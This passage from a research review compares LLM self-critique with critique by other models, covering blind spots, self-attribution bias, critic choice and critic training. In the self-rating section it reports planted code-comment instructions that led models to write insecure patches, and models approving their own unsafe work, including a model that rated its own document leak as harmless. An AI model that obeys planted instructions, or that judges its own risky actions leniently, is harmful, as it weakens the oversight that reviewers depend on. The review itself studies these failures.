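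These accuracy figures don't show whether the model lacked the knowledge to fix its mistake or had the knowledge but didn't use it. A different model or a search tool would help with the first problem, while a different layout might be enough for the second.

### The self-correction blind spot

To separate the two causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the assistant's reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers in a new reply. For example, a model might finish its own reply without correcting the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, but correct a user who made the same claim.

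The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers the right answer 60% of the time when a mistake is in the user's message, but 21% of the time when the same mistake is in its own, it has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. Tsui tested 14 open models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with inserted mistakes and 448 solutions with mistakes that models had made themselves, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%.

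Appending the word "Wait" to the faulty reply cut this by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers. The models therefore already had the knowledge to correct the errors, and one word was enough to make them use it. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, though, so the result can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which was the main problem in the 2023 tests. The method also requires developers to write the beginning of the model's reply, which many commercial services don't allow.

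Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the median example from several common fine-tuning collections, the assistant never uses a word such as "Wait" or "However" that could mark a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure applies to models that answer without reasoning, including some whose reasoning mode was turned off.

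The figure also depends on inserted errors. Tsui repeated the test with the models' own uncorrected mistakes. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, because the rest may reflect missing knowledge. In a pipeline, moving a draft into a user message may therefore leave most of the model's real errors in place.

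The test also differs from self-critique in that it doesn't ask the model to check anything when the error is in its own reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed this difference by giving the same instruction to audit the reasoning in every version of their test. They inserted a false claim into the model's own working, then repeated it word for word as a user message, a calculator result or a note in the system's memory.

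On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected an incorrect claim in 16.7% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own working, 43.4% when a user message repeated it and 70.0% when a memory note did. Repeating the claim within the model's own working raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help, and it caught the claim in 3.3% of cases. Relabelling the claim's source raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 model-task combinations, by 23 to 93 points.

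Chen and colleagues used only 30 tasks per combination and chose tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the claim, so their error rates don't represent everyday use. Final answers also changed much less than explicit corrections, because the models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Leaving the error unmentioned is less of a problem for a system that only needs a final number, but a critic has to name the flaw, especially if its critique will guide a reviser or become training data.

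### Rating the model's own work

Many pipelines ask the critic for a score or a decision instead of a list of flaws. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks such as rating a software patch and judging the risk of an action on a computer. Each model rated its own work in the same reply, in a follow-up in the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the work appeared in a user message.

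They measured the software ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 in the same reply. This means it rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively. The ratings of broken patches rose most, so a threshold that works in a new conversation could let more broken code through in the conversation where the patch was written.

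The effect was larger in some safety tests. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout implied that they had written it. After leaking a confidential document, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of the leak 0 out of 10 in the same conversation but 9 or 10 in a new one. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect, so the remedy for Tsui's blind spot does not seem to work here.

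A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the reviewer on another model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the layouts that had made GPT-5 lenient. Such a test would make the follow-up layout look safe, so the test set needs answers that the reviewing model wrote itself.

Stating who wrote the text had much less effect. When the prompt in a new conversation attributed a patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such statements can still change scores. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients that models had chosen from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the source. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another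 model's raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 on a 1-to-7 scale, whether or not the statement was true.

These results are closer than they seem, because half a point is 5% of a ten-point range, and Chae and colleagues' differences are about 5% to 10% of their six-point range. Their task also has no right answer, which leaves more room for a label to influence the score. It is sensible to leave authorship out of the review prompt by default. Hiding identities also reduces bias in debates between models.

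Without labels, seven of the ten models still gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Much of this difference wasn't favouritism, because some models' selections were better. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The overall preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and removed two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

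### Finding planted flaws

Song's experiment tested the layouts on the task closest to ordinary critique, having Claude Opus 4.6 review the documents with planted errors described earlier. The table compares the fresh review with three other layouts. The last column gives the p-value for the comparison with the first row, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two layouts were equally good.

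| Layout | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, answer alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Writing conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New conversation, request and answer | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Writing conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Reviewing the answer alone in a fresh conversation worked clearly better than reviewing it a second time in the conversation where it was written, with the first review visible. The second review contained about as many complaints as a single review in that conversation, but fewer of them matched planted errors. The difference between a fresh review and a single review in the writing conversation was small enough to be chance.

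The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both. While reusing the records for later work on cross-model critique, Song found that 92% of the complaints in the third single self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The corrected version excludes that run, which had an F1 of 19.4%. Including it would lower the p-value for the comparison with a single self-review from 0.26 to 0.043. Song describes the other runs as unverified.

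The results also varied a lot between runs. The fresh review scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, and it ranked first only in the first run. The reviews also differed in language. Those in the writing conversation were in Korean and fresh ones were in English, but the matching program compared both with a Korean list of errors. Using English may have helped the model reason or reduced its matches with the list, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

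The two fresh layouts are easier to compare because both produced English reviews and differed mainly in whether the critic saw the request. The critic scored nearly five points higher without the request, though the p-value was 0.057. The errors were planted in otherwise complete documents, so the test gave little weight to whether the answer met the request.

### Accepting a correction

A self-critique pipeline could also fail at the last step, if the model that wrote the draft recognised a good correction but refused to make it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and found one edit for each that, according to the checker,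 fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model did the same in a new one.

Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, and outside models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The gap was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive gap would mean that models rejected more edits to their own drafts than outside models did. There is no sign that models defend their own drafts against a verified fix, but Guey and Bougault caution that the test could miss effects smaller than about 13 points.

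Their comparison changes the model as well as the conversation. Rejection rates for the four author models ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the outside models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. A strict outside model could therefore hide some of the author model's resistance. Testing the same model in both roles would avoid this problem.

Authors gave a reason for each rejection, and in 38 of the 39 reasons they cited a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original. Some of these objections may have been right. One author complained that an edit had added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme, a problem the checker could not detect.

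### Why these results can all hold

The experiments give the model different tasks. If the model that wrote the landlord letter has to rate it, the earlier conversation can influence the score a great deal, because nothing in the letter determines what a 7 or a 9 means. If the model has to list flaws instead, it must notice the ten-day deadline and identify it as a problem. The earlier conversation may discourage that, but it may also contain useful information. If someone proposes deleting the deadline, the model only has to decide whether the new version is better.

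*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly distinguishes between detecting, locating and correcting an error. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors while a Claude model detected 10%, so a single self-correction score can hide a failure in one step. The IFEval test skips the first two steps by supplying a fix and its location, which may be why it shows no disadvantage for the author.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments puts the same drafts through all three tasks. They also differ in models and in how they score success. Still, the explanation supports some practical choices. A score that decides whether a draft goes out should come from a new conversation, with the draft in a user message. A second general review should also take place in a new conversation. If a test suite or another critic has already found a flaw and proposed a fix, there is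 less reason to move the model that wrote the draft to a new conversation.

The bias towards leniency is not inevitable, either: the trained Reflect-Reasoning models almost never keep their own drafts.

### When the instruction to be critical comes too early

Putting the critique into the prompt that produces the answer would save a model call, but it can make the model too suspicious. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight prompting methods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Self-Refine's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 18.2%. The accuracy of the simplest method, asking the model to reason step by step, fell from 70.4% to 60.2%.

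Their alternative, MetaCrit, uses four calls. The first answers the question. A monitoring call then assesses whether the answer is valid, given the question, without rewriting it. A control call criticises the reasoning in light of that assessment, and a final call combines everything into a reply. With GPT-3.5 in every role, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 75.3% without the monitoring call and 76.6% without the control call.

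Hou and colleagues attribute the collapse to where the critique happens rather than how it is worded. Their evidence doesn't fully separate the two, because they compared a sentence about trick questions with four long, carefully designed prompts. A fairer test would put that same sentence into a separate review call. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Self-Refine's 75.9% comes from another team's paper and the 18.2% comes from their own run.

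Despite this result, the first prompt can still include the standard. Outputs on the concept-list task above improved when the first prompt described the requirements properly. For the landlord letter, "state a deadline only with its source" tells the author what to do, while "watch for trick questions" gives it a reason to doubt the tenant even when nothing is wrong.

MetaCrit costs about $2.00 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.40 for the simplest method, and takes about ten seconds per question. Its advantage also depends on the kind of question, since extra scrutiny is most useful where the first answer is likely to rest on a false premise. On MMLU, a broad test of subject knowledge, it scored 75.3% with the control call and 75.0% without it.

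### Self-preference over repeated rounds

Starting a new conversation for each step does not prevent self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work, in a long loop. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran up to ten rounds of self-refinement with six models. At each step, the model received only the latest draft or feedback. They defined bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score, so a positive number means the model overrates its own output.

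A graduate student scored 50 examples of Yoruba-to-English translation by hand, on a scale from −25 to 0. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve according to the human scores.

In one example of how the gap opens, GPT-4's first translation turned a sentence about four-month-old mice into one about four rats. GPT-4 and the human rater both scored it −11. After two rewrites, which changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated", the translation still had four rats. The rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

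The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which probably adds to the inflation. If the scores contain random errors, keeping the highest-scoring version favours versions that the model happened to overrate, even if it isn't biased towards its own style. More rounds create more chances for this to happen.

Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias. When neither is available, a fixed limit of one or two rounds at least keeps the model from making minor wording changes for eight more rounds.

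## Using a different model as the critic

A critic in a new conversation can't see how the draft was written, but it still has the same weights and makes the same factual errors. If the model that wrote the landlord letter got the ten-day federal deadline wrong, a fresh copy of that model probably would too. A model from another company was trained on different data and might notice that the deadline is made up. Some programmers already work this way. Song mentions an OpenAI plugin that calls its Codex coding agent from inside Anthropic's Claude Code to review code.

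Some evidence suggests that models overlook their own errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models find mistakes in step-by-step reasoning about audio clips, and compares each critic's score on its own reasoning with its score on other models' reasoning. Only two critics scored higher on their own reasoning, and some of the strongest scored much lower. Differences in general ability can't explain the gap, since each critic is compared with itself, but other models' mistakes may be easier to spot.

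*Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into test environments for AI agents, gives a more concrete example. One model wrote five tasks for a data analysis program and then audited them, and a different model audited them with the same prompt. Both found that three tasks relied on data that nobody had loaded. Only the second model found that a task description gave the wrong folder for a file. It also found a software version mismatch and a fragile outside dependency. The comparison covered only three programs.

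Using another company's model as the critic, however, changes several things at once. The new critic may be stronger or weaker than the model that wrote the response, have more recent training data, or criticize more readily. If it catches more flaws, a stronger model from the same company as the original might have caught just as many. Most tests of cross-model critique have this problem.

### Song's comparison of ten kinds of review

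Song tested cross-model critique on the same ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude. Each contained five planted errors: a false fact, a contradiction, a neglected practical condition, a recoverability gap and a missing function.

Four of the ten conditions were the Claude layouts compared earlier. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the documents in a new conversation, with or without the original request. Each document received three reviews per condition, for a total of 900. The table compares the cross-model critics with the best of the four Claude conditions.

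| Critic | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | request and answer | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | answer alone | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | answer alone | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | answer alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | answer alone | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | request and answer | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
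| Gemini 2.5 Flash | request and answer | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

None of the six cross-model conditions differed significantly from the fresh Claude review. The choice of outside model made a bigger difference than the choice between an outside model and Claude. With the request visible, GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, but only 3.7 points above Claude. This is consistent with a critic's capability mattering more than its origin. The evidence is weak because Song tested only one model at each level of capability, and the 8.3-point gap would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

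GPT-5.4 may also have seen the list of planted errors. Its reviews ran through the Codex agent, which can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its complaints mention the list, but that doesn't rule it out.

Song excluded the 30 records of the doubtful self-review run and 14 cross-model calls that crashed, timed out or returned output the program couldn't read. Eight of the 14 calls came from Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing the answer alone.

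An earlier version of the analysis counted these failures as reviews that found nothing. Counting them that way lowers the figure for this Flash condition from 27.0% to 24.6%, and for GPT-5.4 with the request from 32.3% to 30.9%. The lower figures are more relevant to a pipeline that doesn't retry failed calls.

### Two critics together

Critics with similar scores can still find different flaws. In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review of the answer alone found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, which is statistically significantly fewer than the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair (p = 0.006).

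But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two, so it is better to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 documents where no review failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The gain is 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better critic, rather than from using two different models.

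The figure of 85 is also on the high side, because the headline result uses the best of Claude's three fresh runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. However, most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English, so the language mismatch may have reduced its matches here too.

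Song also measured overlap, the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. It was 52% to 62% for two reviews by the same model and 37% to 46% for Claude and an outside model. Different models seem to miss somewhat different errors. But they also miss many of the same ones, since the mixed pair found fewer errors than two critics with unrelated misses would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third critic, found only two more.

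On older public data, the benefit of mixing models almost disappeared. Song used detection results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of real model errors, covering 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Pairing a self-review with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by 0.5 points over two self-reviews, well within the margin of error.

### Code and documents gave opposite results

The averages hide a large difference between types of document.

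| Document type | Claude, answer alone | GPT-5.4, request and answer | GPT-5.4, answer alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code modules | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions, so the result doesn't depend on one outside critic. On code, Claude did better than any outside model. Song suggests that Claude may understand the patterns in its own code, while an outside model brings different expectations about what a document should contain. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

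Claude's lead on code came from precision, which was 46.9% against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Claude's recall was lower, at 36.7% against 40.0%. Which critic is better depends on who uses the complaints. An automatic reviser may break working code in response to a false complaint, so precision matters a lot. A programmer who can dismiss false complaints quickly might prefer the critic that finds more bugs.

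These figures cover only ten documents of each type and have no margins of error, so they don't support a general rule that the author's model should critique code and a different model should critique prose. They do show that a single average can hide large differences between document types, so a team should test critics on each type it produces.

### False alarms from what the critic doesn't know

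A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge, which can cause false alarms. Song classified the outside critics' 1,995 false alarms by keyword search and attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to such gaps. In 136 of these, the critic claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The classification is rough, because nobody checked it by hand.

In the landlord letter, an outside critic may correctly flag the ten-day federal deadline as invented. But if the letter cited a real state law that took effect after the critic's training data ended, it might flag that as invented too. The prompt can limit the harm by asking the critic to separate "this is wrong" from "I can't confirm this", so that the system looks up the second kind of claim instead of deleting it.

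Filtering complaints by severity works less well with outside critics. They labelled 70.0% of their correct complaints and 54.7% of their false alarms as major or critical, compared with 54.5% and 28.2% for Claude reviewing its own work. A system that keeps only major or critical complaints would discard most of Claude's false alarms but fewer than half of the outside critics'.

### A stricter critic can look like a better one

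Critics also differ in how serious a problem must be before they object. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied this with CrossAudit, a review tool that will not run if the user names the same company for the author and the critic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions. Dong kept 110 defective ones, which passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed hidden tests, and 150 correct ones, which passed both. The tool's usual critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, blocked 10.7% of the defective functions in one reading. With eight readings combined, it blocked 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones.

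Dong then replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with an Anthropic model stronger than Haiku. When Dong counted every complaint, the Anthropic model did better than Terra, as the table shows. Terra seemed better when Dong counted only blocked functions, because the Anthropic model blocked only about 3.6% of the defective functions and 3.3% of the correct ones in eight readings. The tool counts a function as blocked only if the critic grades a problem as a "blocker".

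| Critic, eight readings | Defective, blockers only | Correct, blockers only | Defective, any complaint | Correct, any complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Stronger Anthropic model | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The Anthropic model reported problems in more of the defective functions but rarely rated them serious enough to block. Its settings also made its eight readings nearly identical, while GPT-5.6 Terra's varied, so extra readings helped the GPT model more. Neither set of figures shows which model is better at finding bugs.

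The critic's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Adding one sentence that told the critic to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the number of defective functions it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms also rose by 12.5 points, although that increase could be due to chance.

A cleaner test of capability compared two OpenAI models, neither related to Haiku. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective functions than GPT-5.6 Terra, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Dong labels this comparison exploratory, but the result favours choosing the stronger critic.

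Haiku was a poor critic of its own scientific programs in a test whose instructions named the exact step the program had to carry out. GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 72.8% of defective programs and 36.0% of correct ones, while Haiku blocked about 26% and 18%. GPT-5.6 Terra was much better at telling good programs from bad, but again that may be because it is the more capable model.

An earlier version of these instructions opened with the whole scientific problem instead of the single step. With that version, GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because they solved only the one step. An outside critic needs a precise description of what the author was asked to produce.

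### Self-critique and cross-critique start from different answers

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models critiqued and corrected their own solutions in one setting and other models' solutions in the other. The researchers judged each critique by whether the corrected answer was right.

| Model | Answering directly | After self-critique | After critiquing another model's answer |
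|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy for every model except o1-mini, the only reasoning model. Cross-critique appears to help every model, with gains of 5.1 to 15.6 points. But those gains are measured from a baseline of 50%, because Tang, Li and colleagues chose the other models' solutions so that half were wrong.

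Cross-critique has many more errors to fix than self-critique. GPT-4o answered 94.9% of the school maths questions correctly on its own, so self-critique could raise its score by at most 5.1 points. The other model's solutions were 50% correct, and cross-critique raised this to 84.6%. GPT-4o would have scored about ten points higher by solving the problems itself.

On average, four of the six models also scored higher by answering directly than by correcting another model's answer. Cross-critique makes the most sense when the critic cannot easily replace the author, for instance because it is cheaper or because the draft depends on a long conversation. If the critic is clearly better at the task, it should probably write the answer.

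### A weaker critic can help, at a price

If criticising is easier than answering, a small model could be a useful critic for a larger one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a weak model critique a strong model's answers, which the strong model then revised.

With critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on the IFEval instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved two more with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, rising from 71.7% to 75.0%. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of these problems on its own.

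Jin and colleagues also let each method produce up to 16 final answers and counted a question as solved if any of them was right. This equalizes the number of answers but not the number of calls, because each critiqued answer takes three calls.

At a similar number of calls, weak critiques clearly helped only on IFEval. Four critiqued answers, or 12 calls, solved 84.6% of its prompts, while 16 direct answers solved 77.8%. On GPQA, 12 calls with critiques solved 77.3%, while 16 direct answers solved 83.8%. One likely reason is that a critic can spot a missing keyword or wrong format without subject knowledge, but needs to know physics to catch a physics mistake.

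The tests don't include revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from trying again. In one variation, Jin and colleagues deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, whenever they could find one. On IFEval, 16 revised answers still solved 88.0% of prompts, compared with 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 77.8% with no revision. On GPQA, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain.

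They then trained the strong model on the critiques, keeping only those that passed a relevance check and led to a correct revised answer. The model learned to answer as it would have with the critique in its prompt. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on a set of 121 science questions, though the science score had fallen back to 39.3% by the last round of training. Filtering requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so this method still needs reliable answers when the task is too hard for the weak model to judge.

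### Training a critic on what happens to the revision

Developers can also train a critic, but one that judges solutions more accurately may not help a model revise them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 filtered critiques from a larger model. Its accuracy in judging solutions to the 2025 AIME rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet when the original model revised its solutions using the new critiques, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% after self-critique and 14.4% with no revision. The critiques usually indicated that something was wrong but gave vague advice or repeated the question.

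A better target is the effect of the critique on the next draft:

1. The author writes an answer.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of it.
3. The author revises the answer separately with each critique.
4. A test or a judge scores the revisions, and the scores become the rewards for the critiques.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for programming. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm compares each critique's reward with the average for the same draft:

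advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four critiques leads to a working program, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful critique has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that draft.

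Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 7.9% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. It solved 8.4% after critiquing its own programs and 11.8% after feedback from a trained critic. Self-critique repaired programs for 2.3% of the problems but broke them for 1.8%, while the trained critic's feedback repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%. Three rounds with the trained critic raised the score to 15.2%. The critic had access to the tests only during training, so it had to find faults by reading the code.

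Tang, Xiang and colleagues reward the critic for both its verdict and its advice:

reward = V + λ × S

V is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is correct, and 0 otherwise. S is the share of revised solutions that are correct, and it counts only when the original was wrong and the critic rejected it. The weight λ sets how much the advice counts. With λ = 1, a critic that rejects a wrong solution and whose advice leads to three correct revisions out of eight scores 1 + 3/8 = 1.375.

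They trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps, which avoids generating revisions, and then with λ = 1 for 300 more. With the finished critic, Qwen2.5-14B's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 14.4% to 21.2%. When they kept λ at 0 for the last 300 steps as well, the score was 19.6%, so rewarding the advice accounted for 1.6 points of the gain.

Both teams built the critic from a copy of the author model, so their gains come from training the critic and don't require a model from another company.

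Majority voting, where the author model solves the problem many times and the most common answer wins, is a harder baseline. Before the vote, Tang, Xiang and colleagues had critics discard solutions they judged wrong. The table gives the results on the 2025 AIME with 64 solutions per problem.

| Author model | Vote alone | Author filters first | Trained critic filters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
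| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.0% | 62.9% | 68.1% |

Self-critique added almost nothing to the vote, while the trained critic helped the DeepSeek model considerably. But filtering takes one critic call per solution, which doubles the number of calls, and the trained DeepSeek critic wrote about 8,000 tokens per critique. It would have been fairer to compare filtering with voting over more solutions, using the same total compute, although going from 8 to 64 solutions raised the DeepSeek model's voting score only from 61.6% to 62.0%.

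The 14-billion-parameter critic also helped when larger models wrote the solutions, but not by much. With 32 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, filtering with the critic beat QwQ's own filtering by 1.1 percentage points and plain voting by 1.5, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem competition.

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no tests or answer keys. For these tasks, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare each revised answer with the original. A revision scored 1 if the judge preferred it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge preferred the original. The author model wrote five revisions per critique, and the judge saw each pair in both orders, so a critique's score was the average of ten comparisons. A critique with six wins, two ties and two losses would score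 0.7.

Five small critics trained this way scored between 78.8% and 84.3% on this measure, with GPT-4 as the judge in the final test. The best, built from LLaMA-3-8B, scored slightly above the untrained LLaMA-3-70B (82.2%). The same five models scored only 72.3% to 74.2% when trained instead on which critiques a judge preferred to read, another sign that a critique can look good without being useful.

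With these rewards, a critic that writes out the whole solution scores as well as one that explains the mistake, because the author only has to copy the solution. For this reason, Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed training examples that gave away the answer. When a judge supplies the reward, the critic can also learn to recommend whatever the judge scores highly, such as longer answers, and its advice can then lead the author into reward hacking.

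### Training the author on its own critiques or a stronger model's

If a stronger model writes better critiques, those critiques should also be better training data for the model being critiqued. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on critiques of its own solutions. In one version the model wrote the critiques itself, and in another the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. The researchers kept only critiques that agreed with the known answers.

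The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55.6% to 60.2% whether it trained on its own critiques or on DeepSeek-R1's. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 86.7% of the problems after training on its own critiques and 90.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's.

The stronger model's critiques seemed to help more when the trained model corrected another model's solutions. Of the starting solutions, 23.3% were correct. The untrained model's corrections lowered this to 20.0%. After training on its own critiques, the model's corrections raised it to 33.3%, and after training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques, they raised it to 40.0%. The last two figures differ by only two of the 30 problems.

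*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques within reinforcement learning. When every attempt at a problem fails, a critic explains what went wrong, and the model that made the attempts tries again. The method then adds the new attempts to the training data, giving priority to correct ones.

Qwen3-8B averaged 64.5% across eight reasoning tests with the best method that used no critiques. Its average rose to 68.3% with detailed critiques from a separate model and to 68.1% with its own. Telling the model only that its solution was wrong gave 66.0%, so part of the gain comes from simply prompting it to try again.

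The size of the outside critic mattered little. With Qwen2.5-7B as the author, the average was 46.8% with critiques from Llama-3.1-405B, 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o, and 48.0% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to criticise mathematics. These differences are small enough to ignore, which suggests that a large general model isn't necessary.

In both studies, the model's own critiques worked nearly as well as a stronger model's. Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers, which make it possible to catch a bad critique before it does much damage. Open-ended writing has no known answers to check against, so the quality of the critic may matter more when training on it.

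### How to choose a critic

The evidence supports considering capability first, then difference, then cost.

1. **Collect drafts from the real author model.** Some should have known flaws and others should be clean, so that false alarms count. For the tenant's case, these would be letters that the model actually wrote, some with an invented deadline or an insult. Use separate groups for different kinds of document.
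2. **Give every candidate the same job.** Each critic should get the same prompt and the same material in a new conversation. Include the author model and a stronger model from the same company, because without them a better result from an outside model could be due to capability alone.
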